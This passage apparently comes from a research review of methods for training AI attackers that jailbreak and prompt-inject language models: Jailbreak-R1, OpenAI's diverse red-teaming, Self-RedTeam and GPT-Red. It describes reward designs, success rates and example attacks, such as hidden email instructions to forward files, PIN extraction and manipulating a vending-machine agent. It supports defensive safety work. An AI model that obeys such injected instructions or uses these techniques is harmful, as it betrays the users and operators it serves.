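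Most of the reward comes from the HarmBench classifier's confidence that a reply fulfils the goal. Convincing and specific replies earn partial credit, which Hu and colleagues reduce if the prompt shares too few words with the goal, as another safeguard against drift.

An attack with 120 prompts needs only one success, so Red-TTT concentrates on the best prompts in each batch. Its advantage for prompt *i* with reward *r*ᵢ is

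*A*ᵢ = exp(β*r*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β*r*ⱼ) − 1/*n*

where *n* is the number of prompts in the update and β controls how strongly the best ones dominate. For example, suppose four prompts earn rewards of 0, 0, 1 and 2. With β = 2, their advantages are about −0.23, −0.23, −0.13 and 0.60, so only the best prompt becomes more likely. GRPO would also reinforce the second-best, with advantages of −0.90, −0.90, 0.30 and 1.51. Red-TTT raises β from batch to batch and reuses the best earlier prompts in later updates.

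In the controlled comparison, the same attacker wrote 120 prompts per goal without updates. Its ASR averaged 55.9% across three starting attackers, including the already trained Jailbreak-R1, and four targets, while Red-TTT's averaged 72.4%. Red-TTT did better in all twelve combinations, by 9 to 23 points. Against DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the newest target, the average rose from 47.2% to 63.7%.

Red-TTT and the frozen attacker sent the same number of attack prompts, but Red-TTT also asks the target to grade each reply to calculate the partial credit, which could double its number of calls. The extra calls probably don't explain the whole gain, because the frozen attacker needed about 17 times as many prompts to match Red-TTT in the one combination where the researchers tested larger budgets.

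PAIR and TAP, which give the attacker feedback as text, did worse than the frozen attacker that simply kept sampling. With the same budget of 120 prompts, their average success rates ranged from 5.2% to 24.5% across targets. The attackers had only 7 billion parameters, and a larger model might make better use of written feedback.

Red-TTT's gain depends heavily on its settings. Against Llama 3 8B, with an attacker that had no special training, the default settings reached 66%, up from 49% without updates. Using GRPO's advantage lowered the rate to 50%, and not reusing earlier prompts lowered it to 46%. The researchers may have tuned the system to this case, although it also improved results in the other eleven cases. The reward and the final judge share a classifier, but a separate judge based on Gemini ranked the methods in the same order.

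### Which comparisons hold queries equal

| Comparison | Held equal | Not held equal |
|---|---|---|
| SEMA and prompted attackers | One attempt per goal | Queries used to write or learn the attacks |
| R³ and other multi-round attackers | Limit of 20 target queries per attempt | Calls to helper models |
| R³ with parts removed | Limit of 20 target queries per attempt | Tokens used |
| Red-TTT and the frozen attacker | 120 attack prompts per goal | Target queries for grading |

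SEMA's missing queries are the hardest to account for. During reinforcement learning, the attacker wrote 34,944 series of messages, and the software sent each one to the training target, an open model that the researchers ran themselves. The average number of training queries per test falls each time a developer reuses the attacker. R³ requires no training but needs new feedback from the target in every attempt.

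### Reusable scripts or live feedback

SEMA's reinforcement learning took about eight hours on eight H100 GPUs and cost $19 in evaluator fees. The trained attacker then wrote messages for all 159 HarmBench goals in 25 seconds. Crescendo needed six minutes and many calls to paid models, even with requests running in parallel.

A developer can also save SEMA's messages and send them to other models. Of the AdvBench attacks that succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B, 91.1% also succeeded against GPT-4.1 mini. Sending the same saved messages to two versions of a model ensures that a difference in ASR doesn't come from the attacker's behavior, whereas an adaptive attacker tests each version slightly differently. But a saved set loses its value once the developer has trained the target to resist it.

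Reading the target's replies should help most against targets that refuse often, because a fixed series of messages can't recover from an unexpected refusal. The results fit this expectation. Against gpt-oss-20b, DialTree's adaptive attacker succeeded on about 55% of HarmBench goals and SEMA on 39%, though the two experiments used different judges and goals.

An open-loop attacker can partly make up for this with more attempts. SEMA's success rate against gpt-oss-20b on HarmBench was 91.9% with 50 attempts, compared with 41.8% with one attempt in a separate measurement. At seven messages per attempt, 50 attempts can require up to 350 target queries for one goal. That is affordable on a developer's own hardware but expensive through a paid interface. An attacker that learns from refusals might need far fewer queries.

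## Attackers trained to write a single prompt: OpenAI's 2024 method and Jailbreak-R1

DialTree and SEMA use trained attackers that converse with the target over several rounds, while PAIR and TAP do neither, so if DialTree beats PAIR, either difference could be the reason. It is fairer to compare a trained multi-round attacker with a trained attacker that gets only one prompt per attempt. SEMA's tests included one such attacker, ADV-LLM, which did better than all the multi-round attackers that were prompted rather than trained, so training can matter more than conversation.

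### Why training narrows the attacks

The most successful attacker that Perez and colleagues trained was also very repetitive, and the usual training objective encourages this. Reinforcement learning looks for the attacker π with the highest average reward:

maximise E[*R*(*y*)], with prompts *y* drawn from π

Suppose an attacker has three prompts that succeed 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. It maximizes its average success rate by sending only the first. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) replaces this objective with one that makes a prompt's probability proportional to its reward. With success rate as the reward, the three prompts would have probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15%. The attacker would still use all three, but its average success rate would be 77% instead of 90%.

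In practice, the narrowing is gradual. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an attacker wrote 16 prompts for each of 96 goals in every iteration, with a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. From the first iteration, the successful prompts were more alike than the full set, and training made such prompts more likely in the next batch. Prompts resembling an earlier success were also 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed than those resembling an earlier failure, so the reward favored staying close to earlier successes. Against a target with fixed weights, the attacker had lost half of its original diversity after twelve iterations.

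That experiment had only one run per setup, but Tava's companion paper, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), reports similar results from three runs in which the target also trained. After 24 updates, the attackers kept 61% to 63% of their diversity, while their single-attempt success rate had risen by 58 to 81 percentage points. In two of the runs, diversity first rose well above its starting level, so an early check would have missed the later drop.

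### OpenAI's remedy: varied goals first

In *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI noted that prompted models write varied attacks that rarely work, while models trained with reinforcement learning write effective attacks that are nearly identical. They therefore used an ordinary language model to generate varied goals and reinforcement learning to train the attacker to achieve them.

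Each goal comes with a criterion for judging the reply. If the goal is to make the target encourage daily exercise, for instance, the criterion is that the reply urges daily exercise. Beutel and colleagues got some of their goals by giving a model a couple of examples and asking for 200 more, and others by having a model convert human testers' existing attacks into goals and criteria.

During training, another language model answers a yes-or-no question about whether the target's reply meets the criterion. The reward is the probability it assigns to "yes". A trick that always produces the same kind of bad reply should get little reward, because such replies meet few of the criteria.

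Each goal also comes with an example attack. The examples rarely work, but they differ from one another, so the attacker gets a second reward for staying close to the example it was given. Beutel and colleagues measure closeness as the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the attack and the example. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text, and cosine similarity is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

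### "Multi-step" means several attempts

Even with varied goals, the attacker often reused one style, such as asking for a satirical article about each new subject. Beutel and colleagues therefore had it attack every goal several times and rewarded it for differing from its earlier attempts. The "multi-step" in their title refers to these repeated attempts. Each attempt is a new single prompt, and the target doesn't see the previous ones. The attacker sees its own earlier prompts and a short message stating whether the last one succeeded and whether it was too similar to the others, but it never sees the target's reply.

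Attacks on the same goal share a subject, so they score as alike on an ordinary similarity measure even if their tactics differ. Beutel and colleagues therefore removed the part of each embedding that the example attacks could account for and compared the rest, which they treat as style. Suppose the first number in an embedding represents the subject and the other two represent style. The attacks (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1) have a similarity of 0.9. Without the first number, they become (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a similarity of 0. The separation is less clean with real text, because an example attack has a style as well as a subject.

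If sim is the similarity after this step, the diversity reward for attempt *t* is based on its distance from the closest earlier attempt:

*R*_div = 1 − max sim(attempt *t*, earlier attempt)

The complete reward multiplies four parts:

*R* = *R*_success · *R*_example · *R*_div · *R*_length

The part of the reward for closeness to the example applies only to the first attempt, and the part for diversity only to later ones. The length part penalises long prompts because the attacker had learned to appear diverse by adding arbitrary text. Because the parts are multiplied, the attacker cannot earn a high reward for a prompt that is original but useless.

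### Success and diversity against the baselines

Beutel and colleagues trained attackers about the size of GPT-3.5 against GPT-4 Turbo. For jailbreaks, they used 5,000 training goals and 654 test goals, with ten attempts per test goal. An attempt counted as successful if OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier for unsafe text, scored the target's reply above 0.5. The curiosity method in the table is an earlier technique that penalises prompts similar to those in recent batches. Higher diversity means the prompts' embeddings are further apart. The figures for trained attackers are averages over three runs.

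| Attacker | Unsafe replies | Diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, untrained | 1% | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 96% | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Curiosity method | 69% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| Goal and example rewards, single-step | 89% | 0.11 | 0.31 |
| Multi-step, overall diversity | 86% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Multi-step, style diversity | 79% | 0.14 | 0.48 |

Plain reinforcement learning produced almost the same prompt for every goal. The full method in the last row recovered more than half of the untrained attacker's diversity, and four in five of its attempts still drew an unsafe reply. The added diversity is useful to a developer who wants to fix more than one weakness. It would not help a tester who needs only one success per goal, because plain and multi-step training both reached 100% when Beutel and colleagues counted the best of the ten attempts.

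But most of these unsafe replies didn't achieve the attacker's goal. When the researchers applied each goal's own criterion, the success rate was 15% for the single-step attacker and 3% for the multi-step attackers, compared with zero for plain reinforcement learning. The success reward averaged the criterion with the Moderation API's score, and the attackers mostly learned to satisfy the API. This resembles the intent drift that SEMA's reward was designed to prevent, except that the replies here were unsafe. SEMA multiplies its scores, whereas an average still gives half the reward to an unsafe reply on the wrong subject.

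For jailbreaks, rewarding the attacker for meeting its particular goal contributed little to the improvement. In another experiment, with one run per version, the reward for staying close to the example raised diversity much more than the goal's criterion did.

The goal rewards worked better for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the target reads. No general classifier can judge these attacks, because a link or change of style that one user requested may be an intrusion for another. The goal's criterion was therefore the only success signal. The attackers trained on injections in web pages and were tested on injections in the output of software tools. The untrained attacker succeeded in 2% of attempts, the single-step attacker in 32%, and the multi-step attackers in 35% with the style reward and 42% without it. Style diversity was 0.62 for the multi-step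 attacker with the style reward and 0.56 for the single-step attacker, a difference well within the variation between runs.

Beutel and colleagues acknowledge that their results vary considerably from run to run and are sensitive to reward design. The curiosity method's 69%, for example, has a spread of 42 points. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) describes similar trouble with a diversity term. In one setup, the term slightly lowered success on familiar kinds of goals and raised it on unfamiliar ones. In another, which had worked best without the term, adding it made training collapse.

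Diversity is also hard to measure. Prompts from the curiosity method looked fairly uniform to the OpenAI researchers despite their diversity score. *CoFiBreak* (2026), a system for training multi-round attackers, found that embedding distance partly measures the attacker's goal. It rewards the attacker for covering more strategies and for varying the content in ways unrelated to the goal. The system found 1.6 to 2.0 times as many successful detailed strategies as the strongest competing method. But its strategies come from a fixed list, so it cannot add new kinds of attack during training.

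### Jailbreak-R1's three stages

OpenAI's attacker started reinforcement learning without any examples of successful jailbreaks. *Jailbreak-R1* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, June 2025), which has the same first author as MTSA, added a stage that supplies such examples. Its attacker, built on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes a thought containing a strategy and then a single prompt.

The first stage, the cold start, uses about 2,000 examples. The researchers took jailbreak prompts from an existing collection, removed very long ones and any that didn't match the goal stated for them, and kept 2,000 that differed as much as possible. They then gave Qwen one of these prompts and a goal, and had it write a thought that could lead to such a prompt, followed by a prompt of its own. Because Qwen had written this text itself, fine-tuning on it gave the attacker a range of strategies in wording it was already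 likely to produce.

The second stage is a warm-up on 1,000 goals, without a target model. The attacker writes a group of prompts for each goal, and a small classifier checks whether each prompt is still aimed at the goal. If so, the prompt earns 1 point plus a diversity score *D* between 0 and 1; otherwise it earns nothing. *D* depends on how the prompt's wording and meaning rank against the rest of the group.

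Only in the third stage, with another 5,000 goals, does the attacker face a target. The reward becomes

*R* = 1 + *D* if the judge finds a jailbreak, and 0 otherwise

Under GRPO, a reward based only on success provides no training signal once every prompt in a group succeeds. In this method, more unusual successes still receive higher rewards than typical ones, so training continues to favour variety.

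The attacker still learns nothing from a group in which every prompt fails, so Guo and colleagues fine-tuned copies of the target on harmful answers to make them easier to attack. The attacker trained against the weakest copy first, then against two progressively safer ones. Successes against the original target were too rare for the reward to rise steadily.

Partial credit is another way to handle rare successes. In *A Systematic Investigation of RL-Jailbreaking in LLMs*, Mohammedalamen, Roice and colleagues (2026) trained a small program to choose how a helper model should rewrite a prompt. They compared an all-or-nothing reward with partial credit based on how closely the reply resembled a harmful reference answer. Partial credit worked better against two Llama models and against every target protected by a safety classifier. Against Qwen3 4B, the all-or-nothing reward reached 63.1% and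 partial credit 46.4%. They suspect that partial credit helps when targets refuse often but misleads the attacker when similarity is a poor guide to success.

### Results with and without the cold start

Guo and colleagues tested Jailbreak-R1 on goals from HarmBench, using the HarmBench classifier as the judge. They also trained Jailbreak-R1-Zero, a version without the cold start. AutoDAN-Turbo, the strongest competing method on average, searches for new strategies automatically. The attack success rates, in per cent, were as follows.

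| Target | PAIR | AutoDAN-Turbo | Without cold start | Jailbreak-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 48.5 | 62.0 | 71.0 | 76.5 |
| GPT-4o | 35.0 | 49.0 | 53.5 | 62.0 |
| Claude 3.5 | 18.5 | 25.0 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 25.5 | 31.5 | 30.5 | 47.0 |
| Llama 2 7B | 31.5 | 45.5 | 53.0 | 65.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 32.5 | 34.5 | 42.0 | 58.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5 | 82.5 | 76.0 | 87.5 |
| Vicuna 7B | 79.0 | 88.5 | 91.5 | 89.5 |

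The cold start raised average success from about 56% to 65% and made the attacks more varied. Diversity scores, which use a different scale from OpenAI's, were 0.96 to 0.99 with it and 0.84 to 0.88 without it. The 2,000 deliberately varied examples seem to have given this attacker more to explore, whereas the examples in MTSA probably restricted its attacker. Training as a whole still made the attacks more successful but less diverse, so the diversity reward didn't fully prevent narrowing.

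Jailbreak-R1 beats PAIR by an average of 23 points without any conversation, but part of that lead may come from overlap between its training and test goals, as with MTSA. The researchers' pool of 7,000 goals includes 397 from HarmBench, and they don't say whether they kept the test goals out of training. The version trained without the cold start would have benefited from any overlap too, so comparing it with the full Jailbreak-R1 is more reliable.

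Further training against a single target, Llama 2, raised the attacker's success against that model by only 3.8% and lowered it by 4.3% against Llama 3.

### Prompted and trained thinking

Before they settled on the cold start, Guo and colleagues compared attackers with and without a written thought. The thought didn't improve the attack when it came only from an instruction in the prompt, but it improved the attack significantly after fine-tuning on the imitation data. The researchers plot success rates against the number of attempts and give no numbers in the text, so the result is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

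One explanation is that thinking improves the attacker's planning, but only if it has good strategies to choose from. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter model may have few until the cold start supplies them. If so, thinking would also help a prompted model that already had enough knowledge of jailbreaks, and the negative result may not apply to GOAT's attacker.

The thoughts may also make the attacks more varied. An attacker that first names a strategy can choose a different one in each attempt, while one that starts directly with the prompt may repeat the same opening. Better planning should help from the first attempt, while the benefit of variety should grow with the number of attempts. Guo and colleagues don't separate these two effects.

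A third possibility is that the thoughts mainly improve the training data. The model wrote each thought after seeing a finished jailbreak prompt, so the thought explains existing wording. Every training example therefore links a strategy to the wording used for it, and the attacker could learn this link even if it never planned well itself. Otherwise, it would have to learn from 2,000 very different prompts with no indication of why one goal gets a role play and another a technical question. Removing the thoughts from MTSA's training conversations weakened its attacker, which could have the same explanation.

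*SIRAJ* (2025), a system for red-teaming AI agents, provides some support for this third explanation. It trained a smaller attacker to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. When the reasoning followed a fixed structure, the smaller attacker's ASR was 0.5% above its teacher's, and without the structure it was 5.0% below. The researchers suggest that long, disorganised reasoning is hard to learn from. But the structure also raised ASR by 5.5% on average when R1 was only prompted to use it. R1 reasons at length anyway, so this result is about how the reasoning is organised and doesn't directly contradict Jailbreak-R1's.

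A more direct test would give the fine-tuned attacker a thought written for a different strategy. The thought would be influencing the attack if the prompt followed the new strategy and success changed accordingly. If the prompt barely changed, the benefit would have to come from training. Neither *Jailbreak-R1* nor MTSA reports such a test.

### What a single prompt cannot teach

Guo and colleagues list as a limitation that Jailbreak-R1 cannot use the target's response to improve an attack. In the codeword test, the hint about a wading bird doesn't count as a leak, so a single prompt that asks about the word's meaning earns no more reward than a blunt demand for the codeword. Training would discourage the question if another prompt in the group got the codeword directly, whereas DialTree could reward it for a leak later in the conversation.

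OpenAI's multi-step attacker gets another attempt but wouldn't do much better. It would learn that its prompt had failed but wouldn't see the hint, so it would have no reason to ask about birds. Beutel and colleagues also don't reward an earlier attempt for the success of a later one, so their attacker cannot learn to use its first attempt to find out how the target refuses. They chose this to keep the experiments simple and suggest training the attacker to plan across attempts as future work.

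Part of this limitation comes from the feedback, not from using a single prompt. A trained attacker could read the reply to each attempt, as PAIR's attacker does, and put the birds into a new prompt. But that prompt would start a new conversation that doesn't include the target's hint, so the attacker could learn from a partial refusal but couldn't build on the target's earlier reply.

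## Training attacker and defender together: Self-RedTeam and GPT-Red

Jailbreak-R1, DialTree and SEMA trained their attackers against frozen targets, models whose weights stay the same while the attacker learns. A trick that works on a frozen target early in training still works at the end, so training puts little pressure on the attacker to find others. The attacker can overfit to one model's weaknesses and become less useful against other models.

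Suppose one trick works on a target 90% of the time and another works 60% of the time. If the target is frozen, the attacker settles on the first trick. If the target also learns from each attack, the first trick works less and less often, and once its success rate drops below 60%, the attacker has to change its approach because the second trick works better. Researchers call this joint training self-play, and they usually call the target a defender. MTSA also trained both sides, but in three separate iterations, whereas self-play updates them continually.

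In work at OpenAI, *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) compared training attackers alone with training attacker and defender together. Attackers trained alone did well mainly against the defender they had practised on and were more likely to repeat one strategy. The paper gives no figures for this result. Training an attacker alone does not always cause this much overfitting, however. DialTree's attacker trained against one small frozen model and still did well against twelve others.

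Self-play can also fail if a defender that learns to resist the second trick forgets how to resist the first. The two models may then keep repeating the same attacks and defences. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues tested saved versions of the attacker against saved versions of the defender. Later attackers almost always did better than earlier ones against every version of the defender, so the attacker was adding skills and not just replacing old ones.

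### Self-RedTeam: one model in both roles

Self-RedTeam, which academic researchers released in June 2025 and later revised, uses a single language model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a seed prompt as an attack, then answers that attack as the defender. It writes out a thought before each attack and each answer, and neither role has access to the other's thoughts. Half of the 26,000 seed prompts are harmful and half are harmless.

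Each attack in Self-RedTeam is a single prompt with a single reply, so the method does not train a multi-round attacker. Its rounds of play are training steps, as in MART.

A classifier called WildGuard judges the result. It labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the reply is harmful and whether the reply is a refusal. The central part of the game is zero-sum, which means that whatever one side gains, the other loses. In its simplest form, the defender's reward for reply *y* to prompt *x* is

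*r*(*x*, *y*) = +1 if the reply is safe, and −1 if it is harmful

and the attacker's reward is −*r*(*x*, *y*). The defender tries to make the average of *r* as high as possible while the attacker tries to make it as low as possible.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

The Self-RedTeam paper proves that if this game reaches a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy, then the defender gives a safe reply to every prompt.

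In the simplified version, the defender could earn +1 on every prompt by refusing everything. At equilibrium it can't do better by changing strategy, so it must already average +1, which is the maximum. The attacker can't do better by changing strategy either, so no other prompt would bring the defender's average below +1. The defender therefore never gives a harmful reply to any prompt, including prompts that the attacker doesn't currently use.

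This depends on three assumptions. Training has to reach the equilibrium, but reinforcement learning with two language models may never do so, and nobody can try every prompt to check. The attacker has to be able to write any prompt that would work, but in practice it only explores prompts that its current weights make reasonably likely. The judge also has to be right every time. If WildGuard labels a harmful reply as safe, the defender can give that reply at equilibrium without losing any reward.

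The guarantee would apply to conversations if *x* were an entire conversation and the attacker could produce any conversation. Self-RedTeam's attacker doesn't produce conversations, so the proof doesn't cover how the trained defender handles them.

A defender that refuses everything also satisfies the guarantee but is useless, so half of the seed prompts are harmless. During self-play, the designers also fine-tuned the model on 30,000 ordinary conversations and harmless requests, with answers written by the original model. Qwen2.5 14B needed this extra fine-tuning to stay good at everyday requests. On AlpacaEval 2, which compares a model's answers to such requests with those of a stronger model, its win rate fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play alone but was 38.1% with the fine-tuning.

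### More varied attacks

The researchers also trained an attacker against a frozen defender, which shows what self-play adds. They had GPT-4o sort the prompts from this attacker and the self-play attacker into 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against the frozen defender used the same tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, and it kept writing about disinformation campaigns even when its seed prompts were on other subjects. No tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's attacks.

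The effective number of tactics, which gives less weight to rarely used ones, rose from 1.9 to 4.6, a clear improvement but still a small part of the list of 35. The attacks' perplexity, which measures how unlikely their text is under the original model, also rose to about three times its earlier level. The designers take this as evidence of new strategies, though garbled text also has high perplexity.

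Self-play doesn't always preserve variety. Self-RedTeam's attacks remained varied throughout training, but Tava's attackers became more repetitive even when the target trained too. The two experiments used different models, rewards and measures of diversity, so it isn't clear which difference explains the results.

Private thoughts seem important for varied attacks. When the researchers removed them, self-play's attacks were the least varied of all the versions they compared. As with Jailbreak-R1, naming an approach first may help the attacker vary its strategy.

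The thoughts helped less with the defender's safety. Without the extra fine-tuning, Qwen2.5 14B gave harmful replies to 4.6% of HarmBench's adversarial prompts after training with thoughts and 3.1% after training without them. But on WildJailbreak, a set of disguised harmful requests, the rate was 27.2% with thoughts and 30.8% without.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the designers say the thoughts prevented over-refusal. The model answered 52.8% of disguised but harmless requests after training without thoughts and 93.6% after the full method. But the full method also included the extra fine-tuning, which could account for some of the difference.

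### Twelve benchmarks

The researchers tested five models on twelve benchmarks. Nine measure whether a model avoids harmful replies, two measure whether it still answers harmless prompts, and one measures how well it follows ordinary instructions. For four of the models, the average relative improvement on the nine safety benchmarks ranged from 33.4% for Qwen2.5 3B to 45.2% for Llama 3.1 8B. The fifth, a version of Llama with its safety training removed, improved even more. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

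| Test | Qwen2.5 14B before | Qwen2.5 14B after | Llama 3.1 8B before | Llama 3.1 8B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak, harmful replies | 74.2 | 37.2 | 67.5 | 21.4 |
| HarmBench with adversarial prompts, harmful replies | 13.1 | 6.4 | 25.9 | 14.4 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts answered | 95.6 | 96.3 | 92.4 | 94.9 |
| WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered | 99.2 | 96.9 | 98.4 | 93.6 |
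| AlpacaEval 2, win rate | 36.9 | 38.1 | 24.7 | 21.4 |

Both models became much safer, but neither came close to the perfect safety in the theorem. Llama also lost some general ability.

A fairer comparison for self-play is a defender that trained on a fixed set of attacks and received the same extra fine-tuning. Self-RedTeam's safety results were 17.3% better on average than this defender's. The researchers found that the defender quickly became almost perfect against the attacks it trained on but generalised less well to new ones. Defenders can therefore overfit to a frozen opponent too.

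The benchmarks consist of fixed prompts, so the designers also tested the Qwen models against three attack methods that adjust to the target. Self-RedTeam, which trains against single prompts, gave some protection against conversations but more against single-prompt attacks. PAIR's success rate fell by 39% to 51% in relative terms, depending on model size. X-Teaming, the only multi-round method of the three, still succeeded most of the time. Its success rate fell from 88% to 62% against the 3B model, from 88% to 80% against the 7B model and from 76% to 66% against the 14B model.

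### Separate models and separate aims

Using one model for both roles saves memory, but because the roles share weights, an update that makes the model a safer defender may also make it more likely to refuse to write attacks. The defender would then train against easier attacks.

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (December 2025) presents AdvGame, which trains the attacker and defender as separate models. The game is not zero-sum, so the attacker's reward doesn't have to be the exact opposite of the defender's. The judge compares pairs of outputs instead of scoring each one alone, which may make the reward harder to exploit. Training produces a safer defender and an attacker that can test other models. GPT-Red also keeps the attacker and defender separate, partly because OpenAI doesn't want the attacker's skills in a model it releases to the public.

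### How GPT-Red trains

OpenAI announced GPT-Red in July 2026 and uses it only internally, mainly to find prompt injections. These can be indirect, meaning they are hidden in material such as an email. They can also be direct, where the attacker writes to the target as a user and tries to override the developer's instructions. The codeword test would count as a direct injection, and some of GPT-Red's training tasks are very similar, with a PIN as the secret.

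Wallace and colleagues started from GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's best model. Each training episode begins with an ordinary task, a defender, a fixed place for the attack, and a goal for the attacker, such as getting the defender to send private data to an outside address. GPT-Red drafts an attack and tests it on the defender. The training software then shows GPT-Red what the defender did and often how likely each word of the defender's output was. GPT-Red can then revise the attack and test it again.

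When GPT-Red submits its final attack, the software checks that it stays within the scenario's limits. An invalid attack gets no reward. The software inserts a valid attack into a new run of the task, lets the defender continue from there, scores both sides and updates their weights. The test runs don't count toward the reward.

The training used roughly as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent GPT-5 models, though Wallace and colleagues don't give a figure. They call it the largest documented safety training run.

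### Why the defender has to finish its task

The defenders earn rewards for resisting the attack and for completing the user's original task. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a meeting time in an email where the attacker has hidden an instruction to forward the user's files. The assistant could obey the instruction, refuse to read the email, or find the time and ignore the instruction.

If training rewarded only resistance, refusing to read the email would earn as much as finding the time, and refusal is much easier to learn. Training could then produce an assistant that avoids all emails and web pages. It would have an excellent safety score, but no attack would ever reach it, so the attacker would have nothing left to learn from. The second condition makes refusal a poor strategy, so attacks keep reaching the assistant and the attacker can keep learning. Self-RedTeam's harmless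 prompts address the same problem, but the second condition does so within the same task as the attack.

The attacker's reward depends on achieving its own goal, so it gets no reward for just confusing the defender and spoiling the task. The attacker's and defender's rewards are therefore not exact opposites.

OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), states that training against GPT-Red did not affect GPT-5.6's normal capabilities and that the company also tested for over-refusal. It gives no scores for these tests.

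### A population of defenders

In early experiments with a single defender, GPT-Red's predecessors often settled on a narrow class of attacks, even though the defender was learning too. To fix this, the researchers used a population of defenders that were robust to different kinds of attack. No single kind of attack works on all of them, so the attacker has to find each one's weaknesses.

To test this, Wallace and colleagues trained an early attacker against nine frozen defenders and then tried each successful attack on the other eight. Many attacks didn't transfer, which suggests that the attacker had adapted to individual defenders. Variety among the targets can therefore prevent some of the narrowing without self-play, and a developer without the resources to train both sides could still train an attacker against several different models.

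Self-play seems to produce better defenders. In a controlled experiment on direct injections, the researchers trained copies of a small GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker. Two were frozen, prompted models, one of which could test its drafts, and the third learned during training. The defender trained against the learning attacker improved fastest and was the most robust to attacks it hadn't seen.

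OpenAI finished training GPT-Red before using it to generate attacks for GPT-5.6's training, so the two models weren't trained together. GPT-5.6's robustness is good evidence that GPT-Red's attacks are useful training data, but it doesn't show how well self-play would work on a production model.

### 84% against 13%

OpenAI compared GPT-Red with human testers on a copy of an arena from a 2025 public competition, where the testers had tried to get AI agents to follow hidden instructions. The target was GPT-5.1. OpenAI reports that GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the human testers in 13%. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training.

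OpenAI ran this comparison itself on an internal copy of the arena, and its announcement doesn't state how much time or how many attempts the people had. A success rate is hard to interpret without that information, as GOAT's results with one and ten attempts showed. The announcement also reports the figures as shares of scenarios, but Wallace and colleagues describe the human result as an average attack success rate. If the 13% is an average over attempts, the share of scenarios in which at least one person succeeded could be much higher.

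Some of the gap between 84% and 13% comes from access to the target. An untrained GPT-5.5 that wrote one attack without testing it did about as well as the people. It did much better when it could test its drafts on the target, and GPT-Red did better still. Only the difference between those last two results is the benefit of training. Wallace and colleagues also caution that people may find scenarios or kinds of attack that GPT-Red never considers.

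A second experiment isolates the effect of training more clearly. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 used the same software to attack a coding agent in ten data-theft scenarios, with three runs each. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then got stuck while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

GPT-Red also worked outside these test suites. After practising on a simulation, it attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office and achieved all three of its goals. It lowered the price of an expensive item to $0.50, had the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it at the same price, and cancelled another customer's order.

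### The 0.05% failure rate

According to OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 named in its announcement, fails on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, or one in 2,000. This is a result against the attacker that helped to train it, and robustness to one attacker need not extend to others. Other tests gave less impressive results:

| Attacks on GPT-5.6 | Share that succeeded |
|---|---|
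| GPT-Red's direct injections | 0.05% |
| GPT-Red's indirect injections in the copied arena | Below 4% |
| Saved attacks that imitate the target's reasoning | 4.1% |
| Attacks, datasets and domains held out of training | 11% to just under 50% |
| Human attacks from the 2025 competition | None, after correction of one grading error |

The held-out tests are the most informative, because they include the stronger half of GPT-Red's attacks and agentic coding, a domain that GPT-5.6's injection training left out. Some of these failures may be labeling or scoring errors, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score. MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red* reports a similar figure for some of the strongest attacks, of which more than 90% worked against GPT-5 and fewer than 23% against GPT-5.6.

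The perfect result on human attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because people wrote those attacks for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6.

Even a low failure rate matters if an attacker can keep trying. The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI* reports a success rate of about 3.8% for the stronger injections and notes that many would get through in hundreds or thousands of attempts. If attempts were independent, 100 attempts would have about a 98% chance of at least one success. With a success rate of 0.05%, 1,000 attempts would have a 39% chance.

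During training, an early version of GPT-Red found a class of injection that passes off the attacker's text as the target's own reasoning. Researchers outside OpenAI later told MIT Technology Review that they had developed a very similar attack at around the same time, as part of a winning entry in a competition OpenAI launched in August 2025. OpenAI maintains that GPT-Red found its attack before the other team first wrote about theirs, and OpenAI's paper now acknowledges the concurrent discovery.

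### What GPT-Red can do in a conversation

GPT-Red usually improves its attacks over several separate attempts rather than over several rounds of one conversation. It tests a draft, uses the result to write a new one, and tests that on a defender with no record of the previous attempt. PAIR works the same way, but GPT-Red has been trained for this process and can also write programs that test many variants at once. In one case, it found a secret PIN by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

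Wallace and colleagues found that this kind of iteration helps. With the same number of queries, an untrained attacker succeeded more often when it could learn from each result than when its attempts were independent. But an attacker iterating this way doesn't have to keep a conversation plausible or build on something the target has already said.

GPT-Red's training did include conversations in its jailbreak tasks, where the attacker can steer a harmless conversation over several rounds before making the harmful request. The reward depends on how close the target's answer comes to the most harmful possible one. The software rejects attacks that don't look like plausible conversations or that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the target to translate or rephrase it.

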